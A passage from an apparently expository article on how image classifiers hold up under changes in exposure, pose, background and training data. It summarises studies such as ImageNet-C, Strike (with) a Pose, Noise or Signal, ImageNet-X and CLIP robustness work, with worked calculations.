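On the printed pictures, Lens raised average accuracy across 12 models from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%. This would be useful for phones, which can take several pictures in quick succession. But the advantage disappeared when Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues reprinted 20 of the pictures and photographed them in four new ways (*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, 2026).

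| How the 20 pictures were printed and photographed | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original banners | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

With only 20 pictures, the one-point differences between Lens and automatic exposure mean little. The differences between rows are much larger. Printing the pictures larger raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points without any change in camera settings. The automatic exposures in the original set were also visibly darker and blurrier than the new ones, though the lighting wasn't the same. Lens may have done well on the original set mainly because the automatic exposures there were poor. Yuan and colleagues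 also photographed small models of a dog, a frog and two cars, and Lens had no average advantage on those either. That test had 12 combinations of object and light, so a single answer changes a classifier's score by 8 points.

The last column suggests that better exposure control could still help, but it overstates the benefit. Someone who already knows the correct label picks the best photograph, so a model succeeds if it is right at any of the 27 settings. A program that guessed at random among 200 labels, independently at each setting, would have a 1 − (199/200)²⁷, or 13%, chance of being right at least once.

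### Why digital filters are a weaker test

Researchers can edit existing photographs, which is less work than taking new ones and keeps the object, pose and background the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of this kind, ImageNet-C. It consists of ImageNet's validation pictures altered by 15 digital distortions, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five strengths.

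"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" applies each distortion to ImageNet pictures at five strengths and scores a model by its total errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scores 57 for brightness and 80 for Gaussian noise. On undistorted pictures it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it keeps nearly all of its advantage when the brightness changes but loses more than half of it when noise is added.

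A brightness filter can't restore detail that the camera failed to record. Suppose the rim and handle of a brightly lit mug would measure 300 and 400 on a scale that stops at 255. The camera stores both as 255, and a filter that halves the brightness turns both into about 128, leaving them indistinguishable. Halving the exposure instead would record them as 150 and 200. This example ignores the tone adjustments that real cameras make. Darkening a good photograph also doesn't add the noise that comes with taking one in too little light.

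Training results suggest that this difference matters. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with strong digital distortions, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on their photographs of a screen from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they replaced half the training pictures with photographs from their set-up, accuracy on new photographs of the screen rose by 4 to 6 points. Some of that gain may come from the model learning what their screen looks like.

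Training a network on one kind of digital noise may not even help it with another kind. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on pictures with scattered black and white dots. It did no better than chance on pictures with evenly distributed grey noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. This fits the finding by Taori and colleagues that robustness to digital distortions is a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs.

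*LAION-C* (2025) argues that large web collections already contain most of ImageNet-C's distortions, such as blur and compression, so newer models' high scores may also reflect familiarity from training. Even so, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the features of six CLIP and DINOv2 models often changed considerably under nine kinds of digital edit. One filter, which imitates a view through frosted glass, reduced a zero-shot classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4%. No exposure setting produces that effect, so the result is poor evidence of how well a classifier would recognise a mug photographed in dim light.

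## Experiments that change only the pose or the background

A fire engine is hard to photograph upside down, so most experiments on pose use 3D computer models. A 3D model is a mesh of small triangles with an image wrapped over it, and a program called a renderer calculates what a camera would record from a given position. The renderer can turn the object while keeping its shape, colours, lighting and background the same.

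### Rendering an object at a chosen rotation

Three angles describe a rotation. Yaw spins an upright mug as if on a turntable, pitch tips it towards or away from the camera, and roll tips it sideways. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, calculated the new position v′ of each corner v of the mesh as

v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + T

Each R is a 3 × 3 matrix for one of the rotations, and T moves the object around the scene. For example, a pitch of p degrees moves the point (x, y, z) to (x, y cos p − z sin p, y sin p + z cos p). If a mug is 10 cm tall and its middle is at (0, 0, 0), the centre of its rim is at (0, 5, 0). A pitch of 90° moves that point to (0, 0, 5), so the mug is on its side with the rim pointing along the camera's line of sight.

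Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models of vehicles and street objects, such as school buses and traffic lights. They kept the best 30, judging them partly by how well a network recognised them, and rendered them on plain grey to remove any clues from the scenery. The ImageNet-trained network Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly when the objects were upright and seen from 12 directions and three distances. The researchers then chose all three rotation angles at random, along with the object's position and distance, and repeated this under three levels of light. Accuracy for the median object was 3.09%.

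### What 3% says about everyday poses

People rarely see a bus, a chair or a mug at a random angle. In the random draws, the tilt t between the object's top and straight up satisfies

cos t = cos(pitch) × cos(roll)

When both angles are drawn evenly from the full circle, the object is tilted less than 30° from upright in only about 4% of draws. A network that always recognised objects within that range, and never outside it, would therefore score about 4%. Inception-v3's score of 3.09% shows that it recognises these objects in a very small part of all possible poses, but does not predict its accuracy on a phone's photo library.

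Other settings varied along with rotation. To separate their effects, Alcorn and colleagues took poses that the network had labelled correctly and randomised one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Changes that caused an error (median) | Smallest change that caused an error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up–down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
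| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |

Distance mattered about as much as pitch or roll, so the 3.09% reflects small and oversized objects as well as strange angles. In the last column, a turn of 8° could cause an error from a typical starting pose, but those poses came from the random draws, and the network probably only just got many of them right. It may well still recognise an upright mug after a larger turn.

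The median object's accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between light levels. But accuracy was only about 3%, so dim light could not have lowered it much, and the small difference is weak evidence about how much dim light harms recognition of an upright object.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet's median error on random poses of these objects was 99.67%. An object detector trained on other pictures got 75.5% of the same Inception-v3 poses wrong, which is more informative.

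Training on strange poses helped only with objects the network had already seen. When Alcorn and colleagues added renders of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training pictures, its median error on new poses of those objects fell to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it was still 89.2%. The renders showed only one object per class, so the network could presumably memorise a particular bus without learning how buses in general look from below.

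In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of objects. They collected more than 800,000 3D models from a website where artists share them, rendered objects from random orientations, and found that the accuracy of CLIP-style models dropped sharply. They say that random orientations are how one might expect to see objects in the real world. This is reasonable for a toy thrown into a box, but much less so for a table lamp, which usually stands upright.

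### Newer networks, and objects that are also small

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny ran an easier version of the test on 38 newer networks. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, centred each in the picture, and rotated it about one axis at a time in steps of 2°. Two of the three backgrounds for each object were natural scenes that suited it.

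Accuracy averaged 29.5 points lower in unusual poses than in upright ones. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for the best network, which was trained on 300 million pictures before fine-tuning on ImageNet, to 45.5 for the worst. Most networks did worst when the object was turned by 90°, which often hides its longest side. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes clustered near the bottom, and network design made little difference.

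Weaker networks did better when only the object was rotated and the scene stayed upright, whereas the best ones did better when the whole photograph was rotated. Abbas and Deny suggest that weak networks benefit somewhat from recognising an upright background, while strong ones lose accuracy when the object and background are oriented differently. The networks also differed in their training, since some of the best had been trained on rotated pictures.

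Turning an object around all three axes at once lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 points. Making it smaller as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points, and even the best network was right only 75% of the time. For most networks, a simple product predicted the combined result well:

P(correct when rotated and small) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small)

By the product rule, a network that recognises 70% of rotated objects and 80% of small ones should recognise about 56% of objects that are both rotated and small. The bathroom mug is small, seen from above and in poor light. If the rule also held for other kinds of change, five changes that each left a network 90% accurate would together reduce its accuracy to 59% (0.9⁵). Abbas and Deny tested the rule only for rotation and size, and they leave open whether it holds when more kinds of change are combined.

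Some errors in their test are understandable, since a hammerhead shark with its head hidden looks like any other shark, and a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. Others are harder to excuse, such as when the best network mistook a bicycle for a unicycle and a cannon turned by 90° for a harp.

To see whether the renders resembled real life, Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around ordinary objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes, far less than 29.5 points, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. The objects were mostly in their normal position, so the videos contain few views from below. The videos may also differ from ImageNetV2 in background and camera, so even the 5.2 points can't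 be attributed to viewpoint alone. CO3D is still probably a better guide than the renders to how viewpoint affects accuracy on photographs taken around the house.

### People and networks on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, checked how many of these errors people also make. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, each upright and in up to two unusual poses, which gave 147 pictures. People chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask of flickering noise. All of them later saw the same pictures again without a time limit.

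| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People given about two seconds recognised turned objects as easily as upright ones. The five networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points on turned objects, and the best network reached 70.1%.

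The test was somewhat unfair to networks because Ollikka and colleagues used another network, a version of EfficientNet, to choose the pictures. EfficientNet had got about half of the unusual poses wrong, and the wrong name in each pair came from its guesses. The five tested networks scored 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others. Ollikka and colleagues estimate that EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two scores accordingly gives 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or roughly 76%, for a more ordinary mix of poses, which is better than 67% but still far below what people managed.

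Extra time may not have been the only thing that helped people. In the test without a time limit, the two names were shown beside the picture from the start, but in the timed tests they appeared after it had gone. Without the limit, people could therefore look at a turned stretcher and check it against both "stretcher" and "matchstick". Ollikka and colleagues point out that the five networks couldn't do this, because they score all 1,000 classes in one pass. Time does seem to matter on its own, however, since people scored almost 19 points higher at 150 milliseconds than at 40, and the names appeared after the picture in both cases.

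At 40 milliseconds people were about as accurate as the networks, but they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two viewers are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong in a share

c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

of the pictures. With c_obs as the share actually observed, the consistency is

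κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 58% of pictures by chance. If they agree in this way on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks had clearly higher κ with each other than with people. Using one network's errors to choose the pictures probably raised the agreement between networks a little. The networks may also have relied on similar details. All of them called the stretcher a matchstick, apparently because its legs look like matches, while most people saw the overall shape.

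Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a point of people's best score, so a program can do well on this test. It is a vision-language model, but the scores of the other vision-language models varied too much for model type to fully explain its result. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared. Their scores on this test don't show how well a classifier with ImageNet's labels would do.

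Estimating an object's pose is a different task from recognising the object, though work on pose is sometimes taken as evidence about recognition. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 pretrained vision models by giving each one a picture of an object and having it choose, from 162 rendered views of the same object, the one with the most similar orientation. Because every view shows the same object, the model doesn't have to identify it. A model does well only if its features change as the object turns, whereas a classifier needs to give a mug the same label from every side. A model with 21 million parameters beat one with 1.1 billion on real photographs, but this is not evidence of which would correctly name a tipped-over mug.

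### Cutting out the object and swapping the scene

To study the effect of backgrounds, researchers can edit real photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, including dogs, birds, vehicles and insects, with 450 test pictures each. A program used a box that people had drawn around each object to trace the object's outline, which let the researchers put the object and its background in separate pictures.

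Xiao and colleagues made background-only pictures by taking the largest strip outside the box around the object and repeating it until it covered the object. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds made this way from other pictures. In one version, the new background came from a picture of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, it came from a class picked at random, so the dog might appear underwater.

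| Test pictures | MobileNetV3 (small) | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Object on a same-class background | 69.7% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Object on a random-class background | 56.1% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Difference between the two swaps | 13.6 points | 11.9 points | 6.0 points |

These three networks and two others in the comparison were trained on ImageNet. From the background alone, the five were right 12 to 21% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the object removed, and those were right 40 to 50% of the time. This higher figure, which people sometimes quote, shows how much information ImageNet's backgrounds contain. An ordinary ImageNet classifier uses much less of that information, at least when there is no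 object in the picture.

It is still unclear why the ImageNet-trained networks depend less on backgrounds. Networks trained on complete pictures from only the nine broad classes scored 42 to 46% on backgrounds alone, and their accuracy differed by 13 to 22 points between the swaps. Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer classes and on more pictures, but neither explained much of the contrast. Part of the reason may be that the ImageNet-trained networks have more answers to choose from, since about 630 of ImageNet's classes lie outside the nine. A classifier with all 1,000 labels might call an empty beach "seashore", which is a fair description but wouldn't count as "bird".

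### Separating the background's effect from damage done by the scissors

ResNet-50's accuracy is almost 20 points lower on pictures with random backgrounds than on the originals, but the change of scene explains only part of that drop. Accuracy is already 13.9 points lower when the new background comes from the right class. The cut-out object has rough edges, may be missing parts of a leg or a wing, and is lit differently from the scene around it. Both swapped versions share these flaws, so the 6-point difference between them is a much better estimate of the effect of a misleading background.

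Removing the object causes problems too, because the repaired area still shows roughly how large the object was, and size is a clue to class. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a network trained only on objects against black. Although it had never seen a natural background, it got about 23% of the background-only pictures right, twice the rate of guessing. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds got about 15% right.

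No plain background is neutral, because a classifier has seen few photographs of objects on pure black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore puts each cut-out object on black, on white and on random noise whose coarse and fine detail are balanced roughly as in natural pictures. Comparing the three helps to separate the object's effect from that of any one background.

Xiao and colleagues report in *Noise or Signal* that a network trained on nine broad classes needed the background for 35% of pictures, because it labelled the original correctly but failed once the object was on a random background. Some of those failures must come from poor cut-outs. The paper also reports a worst-case result, that 87.5% of objects could be mislabelled as the background's class if someone chose the worst available background for each. Even if each of 2,000 backgrounds had only an independent one-in-1,000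 chance of fooling a network, 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%, of objects would fail on at least one of them.

The effect of background was getting smaller. More accurate ImageNet-trained networks tended to classify images slightly better from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly removed the difference in accuracy between the background swaps, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

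### When the background is good evidence

Some of that loss in accuracy is to be expected if backgrounds are useful, because a classifier that ignored them would discard evidence. People also use an object's surroundings to identify it, as Xiao and colleagues note, especially when the object is blurred.

Suppose a small white cylinder in a dim photograph could be a mug or a toilet roll. Its shape makes "mug" five times as likely as "toilet roll". In bathrooms, however, toilet rolls are perhaps 20 times as common as mugs. Multiplying the odds gives

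5/1 × 1/20 = 1/4

so the best answer is "toilet roll", with a probability of 80%. For the mug on the bathroom floor that answer is wrong, but a classifier that reasoned this way would be right four times out of five on such pictures. If the photograph were sharp enough to show the handle, the shape might favour "mug" by 1,000 to one, and the room would no longer matter. The trouble comes when a classifier gives the room too much weight despite a clear view of the object, or when it learned from web pictures how often things appear together and the owner's home is different. Accuracy on swapped backgrounds counts every error the same, including those where the background was a sensible guide.

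A background can make learning harder even when it gives no misleading clues. In *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet to tell dog breeds apart. They assumed that the background should not help identify the breed, since a poodle is about as likely as a terrier to be on a lawn. The network still needed fewer training pictures to reach the same accuracy when they blacked out the background, and fewer again when they cropped and enlarged the dog. Centring the dog or fixing its size made little further difference. A network therefore needs examples to learn to ignore the background, and an ImageNet class has only about a thousand.

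The nine classes of Xiao and colleagues are mostly animals and include no household objects like mugs or towels. A fish is nearly always in water or in somebody's hands, while a mug can be in any room, so the 6 to 14 points may not carry over to household objects. ObjectNet's workers placed household objects in assigned rooms, but they also varied the pose and viewpoint.

### Comparing pose, background and lighting within ImageNet

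Experiments with rendered objects and pasted backgrounds don't show which differences matter in ImageNet's own photographs. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people describe how each of the 50,000 validation pictures differs from typical ones. Annotators saw each picture beside the three examples of its class that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the highest confidence. They ticked which of 16 differences applied, such as pose, background, darker lighting or another object in the way, and wrote a short explanation. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the explanation to select one main difference per picture.

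They scored each factor by its error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

By Bayes's rule, this ratio equals P(factor | wrong answer) / P(factor). A ratio of 2 means errors are twice as frequent on pictures with that factor as on all pictures.

| Factor | Pictures where annotators ticked it | Pictures where it was the main difference |
|---|---|---|
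| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Subcategory (an unusual type or breed) | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Darker | 515 | 123 |
| Another object in the way | 219 | 80 |
| Brighter | 95 | 45 |

Pose and background were by far the most common differences, yet most of the classifiers did well on pictures where either was the main one, and on darker and brighter pictures. A vision transformer with 84% accuracy made about twice as many errors as usual on pictures whose main difference was texture, subcategory or something blocking the object. Most of the other models, whatever their design, also made more errors on these pictures.

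A factor can be common and still have a low error ratio because a tick shows that something differs, but not by how much. Two dogs almost never stand in exactly the same way, so nearly every picture gets a tick for pose. But the network learned from over a million training pictures with a similar mix of differences, including dogs standing, sitting and lying down. A sitting dog can therefore get a tick for differing from a standing one, even though its pose is common in the training pictures.

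A common factor also can't reach a high ratio, because P(factor | wrong answer) can't exceed 1 and the ratio therefore can't exceed 1/P(factor). Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the pictures, so the ratio for pose would be only 1.25 even if every error fell on one of those pictures. Using one main difference per picture raises this limit, because pose then covers about 30% of the set, but a rare factor can still reach a much higher ratio than a common one.

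A group with a low ratio can still contain many errors if it has many pictures. Suppose the transformer's ratio is 0.9 for pose and 2.1 for an object in the way. With an overall error rate of 16%, it would mislabel 14.4% of the 15,031 pose pictures, or about 2,160, and 33.6% of the 80 blocked ones, or about 27. The pose group would contain about 80 times as many errors, even though each blocked picture would be more likely to be mislabelled. Most of the errors in the pose group may have nothing to do with the pose.

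ImageNet-X compares different photographs without altering them, so its ratios can't establish causes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the factors with the most model errors were also those where ImageNet's original labels were least reliable. Errors on an unusual breed may occur because the breed is hard for a network to recognise or because the label is wrong. Only one person annotated each picture. The blocked group also has only 80 pictures, and at that size an error rate of 34% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

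The good results for pose are consistent with the results for rendered objects, because ImageNet-X measures ordinary variation and the renders go far outside it. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs lying down, for example, but very few of fire engines on their roofs. The lighting results are limited in the same way, because the 123 dark pictures are all ones that people could recognise well enough to accept.

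The overall error ratios may also be too optimistic for household objects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that pictures of clothing and home appliances differ from typical ones more in colour and pattern, and less in pose, than pictures of other classes do. For that group, the transformer's errors were associated with darkness, texture and unusual picture styles. Someone comparing the mug on the bathroom floor with three typical mugs would probably tick pose, background, darker and smaller, but the error ratios count only one main difference per picture.

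## What changes when the training data changes

In most comparisons so far, the models that lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar photographs had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web pictures and their captions. Its accuracy on ObjectNet's household objects is close to its accuracy on ImageNet, and several research groups have tried to find out why.

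### How CLIP labels a picture

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. As OpenAI's *CLIP* explains, the training task is to pick out, from 32,768 candidate texts, the one that accompanied a picture on the web. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector is closer in direction to the vector of its own text than to those of the other candidates.

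To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a coffee mug". The score for class k is

zₖ = cos(v, tₖ) / γ

Here v is the picture's vector, tₖ is the text's vector, and cos measures how closely their directions match, reaching 1 when they are the same. γ is a small number learned in training. The formula that an ImageNet classifier uses then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the picture of the mug on the bathroom floor has a cosine of 0.27 with the text for "coffee mug", 0.26 with "toilet seat" and 0.24 with "bucket", and γ is 0.01. Dividing by γ gives scores of 27, 26 and 24, which become probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

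This zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples, so the owner of a photo library could add "toothbrush" to the list just by typing it. But the answer depends on the wording, and OpenAI found that good wording sometimes takes trial and error.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart on ObjectNet

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared its best CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

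| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's largest lead over ResNet-101, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative, because ImageNet-A consists of images misclassified by ResNet-50, a shallower version of ResNet-101. ObjectNet's images were not filtered this way, so CLIP's 39.7-point lead there is much stronger evidence. Little of that lead comes from the wording of the class names, since using ObjectNet's own names instead of ImageNet's added only 2.3 points to CLIP's score.

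CLIP scores only about 4 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the real loss is larger, because ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet and choosing among 113 names is easier than among 1,000.

Radford and colleagues suggest that a model that never trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns found only there, but they add that it can still exploit patterns that web pictures share with the test pictures. For example, mugs presumably stand on tables in most captioned web pictures too. CLIP and the ImageNet-trained model also differ in much more than whether they trained on ImageNet, so we can't tell from the comparison alone what made CLIP more robust.

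### Testing the explanations one at a time

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the choice of pictures, the captions, the wording used at test time, and the training task. It measured effective robustness, which is accuracy above the ImageNet models' line.

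Earlier experiments had largely ruled out the number of training pictures as the explanation, because removing pictures at random lowers a model's accuracy but keeps the model on the same line.

To test whether captions made models more robust, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags the photographers wrote. They trained a small CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, so the captions had added no effective robustness.

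The captions didn't help ordinary accuracy in this test either. The CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet when it learned from the photographers' text and 50.5% when every caption was a template containing the class name. Half a million pictures may be too few to learn much from text as loose as one picture's title, "Reflected Duck". To allow for this, Fang and colleagues also started training from OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

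Their other main experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result almost without language. They started with a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

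| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class names found in the text | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models had similar effective robustness. Many of ImageNet's pictures also came from Flickr, so the website can't explain the advantage over ImageNet. One difference is that Mechanical Turk workers voted on ImageNet's pictures, while YFCC's only needed some English text from the photographer. An unfiltered set probably contains more pictures like the mug seen from above. This would fit the results on selection frequency, but Fang and colleagues didn't test it.

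Among more than a hundred variations of the wording used at test time, some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. For example, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2 lies exactly on the line from Recht and colleagues. If random guesses replace a fifth of its answers, its scores fall to about 64% and 54.9%. The line predicts 50.8% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 64% on ImageNet, so the model has gained 4 points of effective robustness while getting worse on both sets.

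The training task made little difference. Several networks that learned from ImageNet's pictures by matching altered copies stayed close to the ImageNet line.

That leaves the choice of pictures, which Fang and colleagues conclude is the main cause. They reach this conclusion partly by elimination, and they don't identify which property of the pictures matters. CLIP's failures are consistent with their conclusion, though. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP read 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and attributes this to CLIP generalising poorly beyond the kinds of picture in its training data.

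*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures and found that larger training sets had the biggest effect. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about size, because the study measured plain accuracy, which does rise with the number of pictures. The larger sets, with 14 million to 940 million pictures, also contained different pictures from ImageNet's, so the effect may not come from size alone. The same uncertainty affects SNAP, where Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that every classifier above 80% had at least 200 million parameters and 400 million training pictures.

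### Similar pictures and copies in the training data

A model trained on web pictures may do well on a test only because its training data contains pictures very like the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They measured the similarity of two pictures as the cosine between their CLIP vectors. CLIP did better on test pictures that had a close match in the training data. For sketches of ImageNet objects, accuracy was 35% when the nearest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when it was almost a copy.

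This correlation doesn't settle the matter, because a clear sketch of a common object is likely to have close matches and also to be easy. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test picture t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and recorded the similarity, s*(t). They then deleted every web picture x with

s(t, x) > s*(t)

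For example, if the nearest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a mug has a similarity of 0.7, every web picture with a similarity to the sketch above 0.7 is removed. After this, no remaining web picture is closer to a test picture than the nearest ImageNet picture is. Accuracy fell on some test sets, but only slightly overall, so close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's results.

The filter still leaves many pictures in the same style. For example, a collection with no close match for one sketch of a mug can contain thousands of other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the group's follow-up, therefore filtered by style, for instance by training CLIP only on natural photographs and testing it on drawings and other renditions. It found that a significant part of CLIP's success on these renditions depended on having trained on pictures in the same style. This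 matters less for a photo library, since ImageNet and the web collections both consist largely of photographs.

In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that training on a quarter of LAION-400M was enough to match CLIP's original performance. But they chose those 100 million pictures for their similarity to six ImageNet-based test sets. The other 300 million could still be useful for pictures unlike those tests, which may include many of the photos on people's phones.

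Exact or near copies of test pictures in the training set are a simpler problem, because memorising them can raise accuracy by no more than the share of test pictures that were copied. LAION-400M has near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet sketches but only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation pictures. ImageNet's own training set has near-copies of 2.67% of those validation pictures, so by this measure an ordinary ImageNet classifier has a greater advantage on ImageNet than a model trained on LAION-400M.

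These rates apply only to one collection. Public test images may also be in other web training sets, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's 400 million pictures for copies because the collection is private. ObjectNet's images have a red border so that developers can find them in training data, but this helps only if developers search for it. A photograph that has never left its owner's phone can't have been copied into a training set.

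### Why fine-tuning on ImageNet can reduce robustness

Radford and colleagues also trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled pictures, keeping its image network fixed. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

Retraining CLIP raised its accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 70.1% (zero-shot) to 75.9%, but reduced its effective robustness, which is how far it exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. Using the line from Recht and colleagues as a rough baseline, the predicted accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.6%, so CLIP's advantage shrank from 5.7 points to 1.3. The retrained model would still be the better choice for photographs like those in ImageNetV2.

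Because the image network didn't change, CLIP can't have lost any features. The new layer must have combined the same features in a way that suits ImageNet better than ObjectNet. It could, for example, have learned to treat a tabletop as evidence for a mug, or fitted quirks of ImageNet's labels. ImageNetV2 shares ImageNet's typical scenes and labelling procedure, which may be why most of the gain carried over to it. Radford and colleagues say they have no confident explanation.

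The loss of robustness is gradual. With its final layer trained on 16 pictures per class, CLIP matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was already less robust. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and others in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

Even so, a CLIP model fitted to ImageNet remains roughly 35 points ahead on ObjectNet of the ResNet-101, which was trained only on ImageNet, though some of that lead now corresponds to the CLIP model's higher ImageNet accuracy.

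### Averaging the original and the tuned model

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, found a cheap way to recover some of the lost robustness. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average each of its weights with the corresponding weight from before fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_tuned

With α = 0 the result is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. A weight that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 during fine-tuning becomes 0.4 when α is 0.5. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original.

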